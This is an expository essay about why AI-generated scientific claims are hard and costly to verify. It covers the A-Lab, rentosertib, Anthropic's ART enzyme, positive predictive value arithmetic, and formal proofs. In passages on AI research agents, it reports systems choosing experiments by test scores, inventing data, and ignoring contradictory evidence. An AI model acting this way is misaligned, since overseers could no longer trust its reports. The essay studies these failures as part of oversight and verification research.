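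Suppose a predicted compound contains two metals that alternate in fixed positions. In a *disordered* version, the two metals occupy those positions at random. With equal amounts of the two metals, this random mixing makes the material more stable by lowering its free energy by about kT ln 2 per position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,200 kelvin, a plausible furnace temperature, that is about 0.07 electronvolts per position. The disordered version is then more stable unless the ordered version is lower in energy by more than this. The predictions behind the A-Lab's targets left this effect out because they described materials at absolute zero, where T is 0.

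Both versions produce nearly the same strong peaks. The ordered one has extra peaks, but these can be faint, particularly when the two metals have similar numbers of electrons, because electrons scatter X-rays. A quick scan of a mixed powder can easily miss them. The A-Lab's check was fast and used an uncontroversial instrument, but the data could not distinguish the new compound from an old one.

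Repeated attempts may have made false successes more likely. The A-Lab tried about 350 recipes for the 58 targets, about six each on average, and moved on from a target when its software detected a success. If, to use an invented figure, the software wrongly detected the target in 10 per cent of failed attempts, and the errors were independent, a target that never formed would have a 47 per cent chance of passing at least once in six tries. The same problem arises whenever a machine keeps generating candidates until its own check accepts one.

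Ceder replied that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software had, and that the aim had been to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory can do. That is a reasonable defence of the robotics, since the A-Lab did plan and run hundreds of syntheses with little human help. But his reply doesn't support the claim that the compounds were new, which was the main reason the paper attracted attention.

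The critics worked from the published diffraction patterns and databases of known crystals. They did not remake the samples, so their own conclusion is also partly an inference. Showing that the ordered compounds existed would have taken more work, such as longer scans or neutron diffraction, which distinguishes some pairs of metals better than X-ray diffraction does. The critics said that automatic analysis of powder patterns and the prediction of disorder still needed work before laboratories like this could be trusted.

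### Seventy-one patients, twelve weeks

Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, says it spent about 18 months and $2.6 million going from a biological target to a drug candidate, now called rentosertib. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. One AI system proposed blocking an enzyme called TNIK, and another designed molecules to do it. The company's chemists made fewer than 80 of these molecules before choosing one in early 2021.

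Finding out whether the drug helps patients has taken much longer. After safety tests in healthy volunteers, a trial in China began treating patients in mid-2023. The 71 patients were randomly assigned to one of three dosing schedules or to a placebo for 12 weeks. The company announced the first results in November 2024, and Zuojun Xu and colleagues published them in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. The 12-week measurement took nearly a year and a half from the first dose to the announcement, partly because hospitals had to find the patients.

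The trial was mainly a test of safety, but the doctors also measured how much air each patient could breathe out after a deep breath. On average this rose by 98.4 ml among the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml among the 17 on the placebo. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the change were 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. The difference between the groups was therefore about 119 ml, with an interval of roughly −10 to 250 ml. This narrowly includes zero, so chance could explain the whole apparent benefit.

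The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. Untreated patients lose roughly 200 ml of lung capacity a year, so a drug that stopped the disease completely would produce a difference of about 46 ml over the 12-week trial. A true difference of 119 ml would mean that the drug reverses some of the damage, which no approved drug reliably does. Nerandomilast, which US regulators approved for the disease in October 2025, reduced the loss by about 69 ml over a whole year in a trial of 1,177 patients. With so few patients in the rentosertib trial, an inflated estimate seems more likely than a drug that much better.

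A proper check would probably take many more patients. The standard deviation of the change in lung capacity across patients was about 190 ml, so a trial needs 40 patients per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 119 ml, but about 160 per group if the difference is 60 ml. Regulators also want to know whether the benefit lasts and whether rarer harms appear. Nintedanib, an older drug for the disease, was tested in two trials that each lasted a year and had 1,066 patients in total.

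Trials like these usually cost far more than $2.6 million. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median trial behind a new US drug approval cost $19 million, about seven times as much as generating the candidate. Insilico's figure presumably leaves out most of the cost of developing its AI, so the true ratio is probably lower. But even if AI made designing molecules almost free, the trial would cost the same.

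Skipping the big trial would be a mistake. Pamrevlumab, another drug for the same disease, slowed the loss of lung capacity in a 48-week trial with 103 patients, but in 2023 its maker, FibroGen, announced that a trial with 356 patients had found no significant benefit. According to the industry group BIO, only about 58 per cent of drug programmes that entered the last phase of trials between 2011 and 2020 succeeded there. These drugs had already passed smaller trials in patients, so false claims must pass those trials fairly often.

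A similar trial of rentosertib in the United States was still running when the Chinese results came out, so whether the drug works was still unsettled more than four years after Insilico chose the molecule. No trial can settle the separate dispute over how much credit AI deserves. For example, chemists had already made other TNIK inhibitors for cancer research, so the enzyme was not a new drug target, although targeting it to treat this disease may have been new.

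### A repeat in a virus

The most recent case also mixed a claim about biology with a claim about who deserves credit. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026, introduced the company's new biology laboratory and its first result. The system involves a *reverse transcriptase*, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Next to the enzyme's gene is a long series of repeated DNA sequences, similar to those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase.

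The search itself was fast. About 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases in roughly 21 hours, according to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026). They picked out 3,500 candidates, narrowed these to 20, and processed about 210 million tokens, the units in which AI companies measure text. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $2,100. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic estimated that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for this kind of analysis.

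*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes repeated units about 200 DNA letters long in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Anyone with the DNA sequence can confirm the repeats in minutes by comparing the sequence with itself. No other evidence is needed, and nobody in the dispute seems to doubt that the repeats exist.

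The next claim is that the virus uses the repeats for something. Anthropic's scientists first looked at data from a 2022 experiment in which another team had recorded the RNA a virus produced while infecting bacteria. The repeats had produced many small RNA molecules. The scientists then put the repeats into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, and found small RNAs again, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. The first test took very little work because the other team had already done the infection experiment. The second needed a laboratory, but it took a few months at most, since the research group had formed only that spring.

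Neither test shows that the enzyme works. Perfil notes that the scientists had not demonstrated that it is active or that it makes DNA from these RNAs. They could test this by mixing the purified enzyme with the RNAs and looking for new DNA, then repeating the test with the enzyme's active site disabled. To find out what the system does for the virus, they could remove it and see how infections change. Both experiments are routine molecular biology, but the second could take many rounds because nobody knows which change to look for. Anthropic's page on the finding, last edited on 28 October, still described the function as unknown.

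The public claims went well beyond this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected the system "could represent a new gene editing mechanism", and shares in gene-editing companies fell. Goel's headline omitted the "could". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report by MIT Technology Review, one wrote in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

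That objection is right that the agents left the slow part, and most of the work, to people. They did only the part in which a computer can both generate and check candidates. Still, finding one promising pattern among 200,000 enzymes is useful if it would have taken a person months. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought it a real change that the AI had received only a broad instruction and had to judge for itself what was interesting. He also told CNN that most of the work is turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

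The argument about credit began within days. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had found the same sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons", but the team had not published the work. He had used Claude extensively, and he told elDiarioAR (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*) that Claude had access to his thesis manuscript and the laboratory's shared folders. The Irish Times (*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) also reported that his team had shared its research with Claude.

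Mestre's two possible explanations are that information about his team's work reached the model in training, or that Anthropic's scientists guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. He thinks the second is more plausible and says he cannot show that the company took his work. Anthropic denies that its team learned from his conversations.

These questions need different evidence. Dated drafts of Mestre's thesis could show fairly quickly whether his team was first. It is much harder to check whether his files entered the training data, because only Anthropic has the records, and proving the files are absent means searching all of them. Records of Claude's search would help show how much people directed it. Yoon and colleagues say that transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats while reading the DNA directly. A reader would also want to see the instructions, how people prepared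 the data and whether they ran earlier searches. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

Novelty was also a matter of degree. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described the enzyme in one of these viruses, along with an adjacent stretch of noncoding DNA. The agents searched the literature before reporting the system as new, but such a search can't find a result in an unpublished thesis.

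The dispute about credit doesn't affect whether the enzyme works. It matters slightly to the biology because agreement between two groups is some evidence that a conclusion is right if they reached it independently. If Claude learned the conclusion from Mestre, the agreement adds no evidence.

The two groups don't fully agree. Mestre says the system is nothing like CRISPR and is a kind of *retron*, a reverse transcriptase that makes DNA from an RNA template encoded beside it. He told elDiarioAR that his team had already characterised the sequences and their RNAs. If that work includes good evidence that the enzyme makes DNA, publishing it could answer the main biological question sooner than new experiments at Anthropic would.

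### What makes a check cheap

Four features made some of these checks much easier than others. The claim had a *measurable target*, meaning both sides could say in advance which observation would count as success. That observation was possible after a *short delay*. Specialists *agreed on the instrument* for making it. The claim was also *narrow*, asserting little more than the instrument could measure.

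An easy check with most of these features can still pass false claims. The A-Lab's scans were quick and used a standard instrument, but a known compound could be mistaken for a new one. CASP added further protection by hiding the answers from contestants and having somebody else do the scoring. The features also don't cover who funds or produces the evidence. CASP relies on structures that cost about $100,000 each, and Anthropic's first test of ART relied on another team's infection experiment.

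Money can improve some of these features more than others. A richer laboratory can buy a better diffractometer, while researchers can narrow a claim without spending anything by leaving out the word "new". More hospitals could recruit patients for a rentosertib trial faster, but measuring the drug's effects over a year would still take a year.

| Claim | Measurable target | Short delay | Agreed instrument | Narrow claim |
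|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures accurately | Yes, distance from the withheld structure | Yes, seconds to score once the structure exists | Yes, experimental structures | Yes for average accuracy, no for "solving" folding |
| LK-99 is a room-temperature superconductor | Yes, zero resistance and an expelled magnetic field | Yes, days to make and test a sample | Yes, standard electrical and magnetic tests | Yes, one material with a published recipe |
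| The A-Lab made 41 new compounds | Partly, because known compounds could give a similar pattern | Yes, minutes per scan | Partly, because chemists accept diffraction but disputed the automatic analysis | No, it also asserted that the compounds were new |
| Rentosertib helps patients with pulmonary fibrosis | Yes, lung capacity compared with a placebo | No, about a year of treatment plus recruitment | Yes, breathing tests in a randomised trial | Partly, because it covers one disease but also lasting benefit and rare harms |
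| Claude discovered a new enzyme system | Yes for the repeats and the enzyme's activity, not yet for its role in the virus | Minutes for the repeats, probably much longer for the role | Yes for sequences and RNA, no for "autonomous" | No, it combined a pattern, a possible function and a claim to credit |

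## When claims are cheap and tests are scarce

How far to trust a claim that has passed a test depends on the share of tested claims that were true to begin with, as well as on the features that make a single claim easy to check. If a laboratory runs the same test equally well on two batches of hypotheses, the hypotheses that pass can be mostly true in one batch and mostly false in the other.

### Ten good compounds in a thousand

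Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 compounds that might slow the growth of a tumour, and 1 per cent of them do. The laboratory's test has a power of 80 per cent, so it detects eight real effects out of ten. Its false-positive rate is 5 per cent, so one ineffective compound in twenty also passes. The first round of testing therefore passes 8 of the 10 effective compounds and about 50 of the 990 ineffective ones. Only about 14 per cent of the compounds that pass are effective.

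Statisticians call this share the *positive predictive value*, or PPV. With p for the share of hypotheses that are true, s for the power and f for the false-positive rate,

PPV = ps/(ps + (1 − p)f)

The laboratory can improve s and f by running a better test, but p depends on whoever supplied the hypotheses.

Each independent test that a hypothesis passes multiplies its odds of being true by s/f, which is 16 here. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 16 to 99 after one test, 256 to 99 after two, and 4,096 to 99 after three.

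| Round | Tests | True hypotheses that pass | False hypotheses that pass | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| 2 | about 58 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| 3 | about 9 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% |

The laboratory runs about 1,066 tests, nearly all of them in the first round, and makes about five discoveries. It loses the other five good compounds because each round rejects a fifth of the good ones that remain. Each discovery takes about 208 tests, which would cost about $11 million at the cancer project's $53,000 per experiment.

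If 10 per cent of the starting compounds are good, one test gives a PPV of 64 per cent and two give 97 per cent. The laboratory needs 80 compounds and about 90 tests to make five discoveries, a twelfth as many tests as before.

A faster generator does not reduce the number of tests needed per discovery. If an AI proposes 10,000 compounds in the time it used to take to propose 1,000, and the share of good ones stays at 1 per cent, the laboratory still needs 208 tests per discovery and has a longer queue. Cory-Wright notes in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review cannot easily grow at the same rate as AI-generated ideas. If the AI is faster because it is less selective, the laboratory is worse off, because with one good compound in 1,000, a single test gives a PPV below 2 per cent.

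A proof assistant doesn't have this problem, because f is practically zero. With f at zero, the formula gives a PPV of 100 per cent for any p above zero, and bad proofs waste only computing time, however many there are.

### How low is p?

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis made this arithmetic famous in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). He estimated that a finding from a large, well-run randomised trial is true about 85 per cent of the time if the treatment had an even chance of working beforehand. For exploratory epidemiology, where one tested relationship is true for every ten that are false, he put it at about 20 per cent.

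Both estimates allow for *bias*, u, which is the share of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive. Without this allowance, the trial's figure would be 94 per cent. Bias does more damage when p is low. In the example of the 1,000 compounds, a u of 10 per cent raises the number of useless compounds that pass one test from 50 to about 144 and reduces the PPV from 14 to about 5 per cent.

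The claim in his title depends on the values he assumed for p and u. Nobody can measure p directly, but one can estimate it by working backwards from replications. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* does part of this calculation for the cancer project. Of the papers whose replication the team completed, five held up in important parts, four did not, six gave equivocal results and two could not be interpreted. Counting half of the equivocal ones as successes puts the PPV at about a half. If the original tests had 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-positive rate, about 6 per cent of the hypotheses were true when researchers first tested them. This estimate is rough, since bias in the original studies would make the true p higher, but it suggests that 1 and 10 per cent are plausible values of p for human science. Nobody has a comparable figure for hypotheses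 from AI.

### Ten laboratories, one result

The factor of 16 applies only if somebody counts all the tests. Suppose ten laboratories each test all 1,000 compounds, and journals publish only the positive results. A useless compound now has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once, so about 400 of them appear in print beside the ten good ones. The PPV falls to 2.5 per cent, despite ten times as much testing.

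Publishing the negative results would fix this. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) extends Ioannidis's formula to cases where readers know how many of n studies were positive. Under the extended formula, accepting only compounds that passed at least four of the ten tests gives a PPV of 91 per cent.

Their calculation assumes that the studies are unbiased and fail independently, and even a few exceptions can greatly reduce the PPV. Suppose 1 per cent of the useless compounds, about ten, pass every time because of a flaw that all the tests share, such as a dye that reacts with the compound. Three rounds then leave about five good compounds and ten useless ones, a PPV of 34 per cent instead of 98. A fourth round would lower the PPV further, because it would reject a fifth of the good compounds and none of those ten.

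### 341 papers from one survey

Checking a hypothesis against the data that suggested it hardly tests it. If an AI searches a dataset for the pair of variables with the strongest association and then checks that association in the same dataset, the association is bound to pass. For a hypothesis chosen this way, f is 100 per cent, whatever significance level the paper reports.

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) makes such searches easy. It interviews and examines around 10,000 people in each two-year cycle, and free software downloads the results into analysis programs. The latest release has more than 700 variables, which form about 245,000 pairs. Even if no two variables were related, about 12,000 pairs would be significant at the 5 per cent level.

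Suchak, Aliu and colleagues found 341 papers that each linked a single factor in NHANES to a health condition (*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, 2025). Researchers published about four a year until 2021, then 190 in 2024 up to early October. The timing suggests that AI helped write many of them, but the study doesn't show which ones.

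Twenty-eight of these papers reported something associated with depression, from blood cadmium to poor dental health. None corrected for the other 27 associations. When Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for 28 tests, only 13 of the associations remained significant. For example, the link with muscle mass had a p-value of 0.008, which looks convincing on its own, but the correction raised it to 0.059. The associations that lost significance may still be real, but the correction covered only published associations and would have been stricter if it had included every failed attempt.

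Researchers can also choose which years to analyse. Two of the papers related the same measure of inflammation to diabetes. One used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, though the survey had usable data from 1999 to 2020. Ten of 14 papers on that measure used only part of the available data.

Some of the papers look like replications of one another but may not be independent tests. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* counts 411 NHANES papers that examined the same exposure and the same outcome as at least one other paper. There were 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of papers using the survey only doubled. Three pairs of exposure and outcome had six papers each. If six papers that agree analysed the same people, they count as one test, because a sampling accident would appear in all of them.

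The usual remedy is to hide part of the data, search the rest for hypotheses, and test the best one once on the hidden part. This brings f back to 5 per cent, but only the first time the hidden part is used. If an AI tests twenty false hypotheses on it, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

Geneticists found a better answer in a stricter statistical threshold. Ioannidis imagined a study of 100,000 gene variants, ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-positive rate, only 0.12 per cent of the statistically significant associations would be real. Geneticists now normally demand a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which would raise that share to 99.9 per cent. Keeping the same power at that threshold takes about seven times as many people. Researchers can therefore manage a large number of hypotheses if they count all of them and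 can collect more data. The stricter threshold protects against chance findings but not against a flaw shared across the measurements.

### Selected because they passed

AI systems that do research can make the same mistake inside a single project. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers invented a task so that neither system could have seen the answers in training. In this task, a program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

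Neither system trained on the test data, but each used test scores to choose which experiments to report, favouring those with strong test scores even when their results on other data were weak. Suppose a system tries ten methods, each with a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and scores each on 1,000 test questions. The best will score about 72 per cent by luck alone, and a reader who sees only that method will mistake the extra two points for an improvement.

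*OmniScientist* (2026) describes an AI system whose drafts must pass checks written in ordinary code, and lists what those checks rejected over 36 runs. Two-thirds of the rejections were for selecting results badly, typically by running many analyses and presenting a non-significant result as a finding. The checks caught only one number with no source in the system's own output, so invented numbers seem to have been rare in these runs.

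After a rejection, the agent receives the reason and tries again until the draft passes or the agent runs out of steps. Retrying is sensible when the draft lacks a required field, but riskier when the check is a judgment that can be wrong, as with the A-Lab's repeated recipes.

### The contamination trap

The damage can build up if the AI also learns from whatever passed. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a loop in which a model generates candidates, a verifier accepts some, and the accepted ones go into a store that developers use to retrain the model. Let M be the share of the model's output that is true and new, and U the share that is false. The rest is true but already known. When the candidates are varied enough that repeats within a batch are rare, the fraction of new entries that are false is about

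fU/(sM + fU)

where s and f are again the pass rates of true and false candidates.

Suppose U is 50 per cent, s is 80 per cent and f is 1 per cent. When M, the share of output that is both new and true, is 20 per cent, only 3 per cent of the new entries are false. M falls as the model uses up the easy discoveries. At 1 per cent, 38 per cent of the new entries are false, and at 0.1 per cent, 86 per cent are, even though the verifier hasn't got worse. To keep the false fraction at 10 per cent as M falls from 20 to 0.1 per cent, the verifier would have to go from passing one false candidate in 28 to passing one in about 5,600.

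Retraining can then make the model repeat its mistakes. In the *NOVA* model, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of generating an accepted result rather than one the model hasn't found yet. If that multiplier is 1.1, fifty rounds raise the odds by a factor of 117. The model keeps generating false results that were accepted early, and it may never find some true ones. Developers can limit this drift by pulling the model back towards a fixed starting point in each round, but the false results stay in the store.

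Avestimehr and colleagues say developers can run the loop almost safely in formal theorem proving, because a proof assistant keeps f near zero. Their model is probably too pessimistic about empirical science in one respect, because it treats the true results as a fixed list that gradually runs out. A real discovery, such as a new kind of microscope, can make many further discoveries easy, and M would then rise again. But the formula doesn't depend on why M is low, so it applies to any field where new findings have become rare.

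### What it used to cost to write a paper

Ma's argument that AI has made papers easier to write but not to check is partly an argument about p. When a plausible paper took months of skilled work, few people would write one about a result they didn't believe, so the effort required screened out a lot of bad work before it reached a referee. AI has removed much of that effort and therefore much of the screening.

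In the formula, p has fallen while s and f have stayed the same. Suppose referees accept 80 per cent of sound papers and 20 per cent of unsound ones. If half the submissions are sound, 80 per cent of the accepted papers are sound. If only a tenth of the submissions are sound, that share falls to 31 per cent, even though the referees are as careful as before. They may not be able to stay as careful. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, mention reports that papers like those from NHANES have been overwhelming some journals.

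Ma doubts that better AI will solve this by itself. Paper mills, which sell low-quality or invented papers to people who need publications, can keep using the cheapest model. Ma also argues that checking is harder to run in parallel than writing. This argument is convincing for experiments but not for rerunning code.

### Verdict: uncertain

If AI could sort true claims from false ones before laboratory testing, p would rise and the queue would shrink. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* (ICML 2026) tested whether AI can do this sorting, using pipelines in which AI agents criticise claims and try to refute them. It used five language models and three kinds of task: checking biomedical claims, judging simulated statistical experiments and deciding whether an idea was new.

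The pipelines mostly withheld judgment. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o answered "uncertain" so often that the *false discovery rate*, the share of accepted claims that are false, could not be calculated in many conditions. GPT-5.4 instead labelled nearly all claims valid, and its false discovery rate was 75 per cent. Accepting every claim would give a rate equal to the share of all claims that are false, so this figure suggests that GPT-5.4 barely separated true claims from false ones. The rate rose for all five models when they repeatedly refined their own work.

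Withholding judgment is safe, but it leaves the overseer with as many claims to test as before. The overseer needs a high ratio of s to f. A pipeline that passes nearly everything has a ratio close to 1, so it barely changes the odds. The two cautious models were old by the time of the conference, and newer ones may do better, but GPT-5.4, the most recent of the three, made the more dangerous error.

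Even in mathematics, models have trouble identifying their own correct answers without a proof assistant. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had models from two leading families answer each of 86 competition problems eight times. The eight answers included a correct one far more often than the model could identify it.

### 108 ways to attack MYC

Google's Co-Scientist is a system of AI agents that propose hypotheses, then debate and rank them. Infobae, drawing on a feature in *Nature*, reports that Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked it one evening in July 2026 for ways to attack MYC, a protein that is overactive in most cancers and that drug developers have failed to block for decades. By morning it had read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected 107 of them.

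Co-Scientist's remaining idea was to glue together the clusters of proteins that switch on the MYC gene until the cell could no longer read the DNA. Her laboratory had been thinking about dissolving the clusters, and her colleague Kalon Overholt said they had never thought of anything like gluing them together.

The experts did their most valuable filtering before the search began. Pertl and Overholt spent almost an hour correcting Co-Scientist's interpretation of the question. It had treated the clusters as the drug instead of the target, and as always switching genes on, when some switch them off. Without those corrections, all 108 strategies would have addressed the wrong problem, and ranking them would not have fixed that.

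Weeks later Pertl repeated the request, adding the time and money available to a doctoral student, and Co-Scientist found no viable hypothesis. The first answer had been interesting only if one ignored what it would take to test it. For a laboratory that can run only a few experiments, the second answer may have been more useful.

Co-Scientist picked one strategy out of 108. Nobody knows how good the other 107 were, so rejecting them doesn't show that the selection was rigorous. If only one of the 108 would work, a random pick would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. The account gives no laboratory result for the strategy Co-Scientist picked, so we can't tell how much better than chance its ranking was.

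### Letting the AI rank and test

Other cases give some reason to think that the ranking is better than random. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) describes a question about how certain tailless viruses get into bacteria. Co-Scientist's main hypothesis was that they use the tails of other viruses. Tiago Dias da Costa of Imperial College London and his colleagues had spent years reaching the same answer and were keeping it private during a patent application. Although *New Scientist* reported that the material given to Co-Scientist included an earlier paper by the group about such tail-stealing, the system did rank the correct hypothesis first.

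Another suggestion has passed a laboratory test. Researchers at Stanford used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, and it proposed vorinostat, a cancer drug. According to Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026), the drug reduced one fibrosis-related change, in how cells package their DNA, by 91 per cent in lab-grown miniature livers. This result doesn't establish whether vorinostat helps patients, which would take much longer to test.

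Somebody chose to report these successes, so they can't be used to estimate p. A laboratory could estimate it by testing the AI's top 100 suggestions and another 100 picked at random from the rest of its list. If 10 per cent of the first group work and 1 per cent of the second, following the ranking saves the laboratory most of the tests it would otherwise need to find a success, even though nine in ten of the top suggestions fail.

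AI can also improve the tests. In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025), Huang, Jin and colleagues present POPPER, a system whose agents work out what a hypothesis implies and then run a series of tests that could refute it. They report that it tested biological hypotheses about as well as human scientists did, in a tenth of the time.

A series of tests normally gives a false hypothesis many chances to pass. POPPER avoids this by turning each result into an *e-value*, a number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is false. One standard way to convert a p-value p is e = 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.01 gives 5 and a p-value of 0.5 gives about 0.7. POPPER multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 20. Two results with p-values of 0.01 are enough, since 5 × 5 = 25. A false hypothesis has at most a one in twenty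 chance of ever reaching 20, however many tests the agents run and whenever they stop.

This controls f for each hypothesis, but a batch with few true hypotheses still needs a stricter limit on f. If 1 per cent are true and power is 80 per cent, an f of 5 per cent would again give a PPV of 14 per cent. Raising the threshold from 20 to 1,000 would lower f to 0.1 per cent and, if power stayed the same, raise the PPV to about 89 per cent. Keeping the same power would take more data. The guarantee also holds only if each test bears on the hypothesis.

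A fixed rule for the verdict also helps because agents often disregard their own results. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a 2026 study of agents working on chemistry problems, such as identifying the substances in an unknown solution. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68 per cent of 619 tasks, and used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26 per cent of the time. The researchers had not yet tried the benchmark on models trained to reason step by step, which may do better. If an agent designs an excellent test but ignores the result, f doesn't change, whereas a program that multiplies e-values counts every result, including the unwelcome ones.

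## What an AI can supply to make its empirical claims cheaper to check

A proof assistant's kernel can check a formal proof no matter who wrote it, but measurements can't be checked this way. Suppose an AI running a laboratory reports that it tested 1,000 compounds on a harmful bacterium and that 437 killed it. It could have made up a plausible table of results in seconds without testing anything, and Nihar Shah's group has already caught two AI research systems inventing data. The AI could also have tested 3,000 compounds and left out the 2,000 that didn't suit its conclusion. Either table would look the same as an honest one, so the overseer has to trust the source or collect the data again.

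Some instruments can attach a digital signature to each reading, a code that stops matching if anyone changes the reading. The signature shows which instrument produced the reading, but not which compound was in the dish or how many readings the AI left out.

The AI can still supply things that reduce how much the overseer has to judge or measure.

| What the AI hands over | What the overseer does | What stays unchecked |
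|---|---|---|
| A formal argument from the data to the conclusion | Judges the premises and runs the kernel | Whether the data are genuine |
| A graph of claims, evidence and assumptions | Inspects the parts that look weakest | Whether the evidence is genuine |
| A prediction fixed before the data exist | Compares it with data from another source | Whether the theory behind the prediction is right |
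| Its own report of many outcomes, alongside a competing AI's | Tests one outcome on which the reports differ | Anything that both AIs got wrong |

### Fifty balls in a box

Medvedev and colleagues proposed a system in November 2026 in which an AI turns a scientific question into a mathematical model and lists the assumptions it needs. A person approves or rejects each assumption. The AI then derives the answer in Lean, whose kernel checks every step.

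One of their test questions concerns a box of 50 balls. Somebody has drawn ten, all black. Across similar boxes, the share of black balls averages 75 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. How likely is the next ball to be black?

The probability depends on whether the drawn balls go back in the box and on how the share of black balls varies between boxes. Under a common assumption about that variation (the beta-binomial distribution), it is about 82 per cent if the balls stay out and 84 per cent if they go back. If instead half the boxes are about 65 per cent black and the other half about 85 per cent, the average and standard deviation are the same, but the probability with the balls kept out is about 80 per cent. Lean would accept a correct proof of any of these figures, so a person has to decide which assumptions describe the box.

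Two AI agents, based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each correctly answered this question and three others, which were about the fish in a lake, salting water before it boils, and a cooling cup of coffee. A person had to read 292 of the 2,277 lines in their eight proofs, or about an eighth. Lean checked the agents' attempts 130 times, and the human reviewer reviewed them 27 times.

These figures measure only reading, which may be a small part of checking a claim. A premise stating the delay in OPERA's cable takes a few seconds to read, but it was false for more than three years before the team found out. The test questions were also small, and the fish data came from a simulation, so nobody had to check whether the data were genuine.

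A long list of premises can also contradict itself, in which case every conclusion follows from it. To rule this out, the AI can describe an imaginary situation in which all the premises hold and have Lean check that they hold in it. This shows that the premises are consistent, but not that they are true.

Formal arguments can still prevent expensive mistakes. Cornelio and colleagues recall that NASA lost a $125 million spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because somebody read thruster data in imperial units as metric. If a formal argument attaches a unit to every quantity, the kernel rejects any step that mixes units. But the proof still passes if a premise gives the wrong unit for the original data.

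A general law can't be deduced from any number of observations, so Medvedev and colleagues say that formalising one requires further assumptions, such as a probability model. Lean can then check, for example, that the data give the law a probability of 99 per cent under that model, which is weaker than proving the law.

Cornelio and colleagues describe AI-Descartes, a system that finds formulas that fit the data and then uses a theorem prover to check which of them follow from accepted theory. This helps remove formulas that fit by accident. So far such methods work only for certain problems in the physical sciences, and they would reject a correct discovery that contradicts accepted theory, such as Shechtman's discovery of quasicrystals.

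### A guarantee about a model

*Guaranteed Safe AI* is a proposal for proving that an AI's actions are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes three components. A *world model* describes the AI's environment, a *safety specification* states, in terms of that model, what must not happen, and a *verifier* provides a quantitative guarantee of how far the AI satisfies the specification. For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, and the specification might limit the probability that blood sugar falls dangerously low.

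The guarantee is about the model, and the patient may differ from it. Let Δ be the total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) between what the model predicts and what really happens. Then

P(harm in reality) ≤ P(harm in the model) + Δ

If the verifier proves that the model's probability of harm is at most one in a million, but Δ could be one in a thousand, the real probability could be about one in a thousand. Reducing Δ takes evidence about patients, not further proof. Ruling out a single kind of failure that happens once in a million cases takes about three million observations without that failure, by the same rule that gave 59 patients for a 5 per cent error rate.

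The proposal grades world models by level. At Level 0 there is no model, and at Level 1 the model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. Level 5 also uses no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world, but hardly any useful claim about a patient is true in all of them. For lower levels, the paper proposes that people be able to audit the relevant parts of the model or monitor them while the AI runs. A monitor could stop the pump when the patient's blood sugar departs from the model's predictions, if it detects the difference in time.

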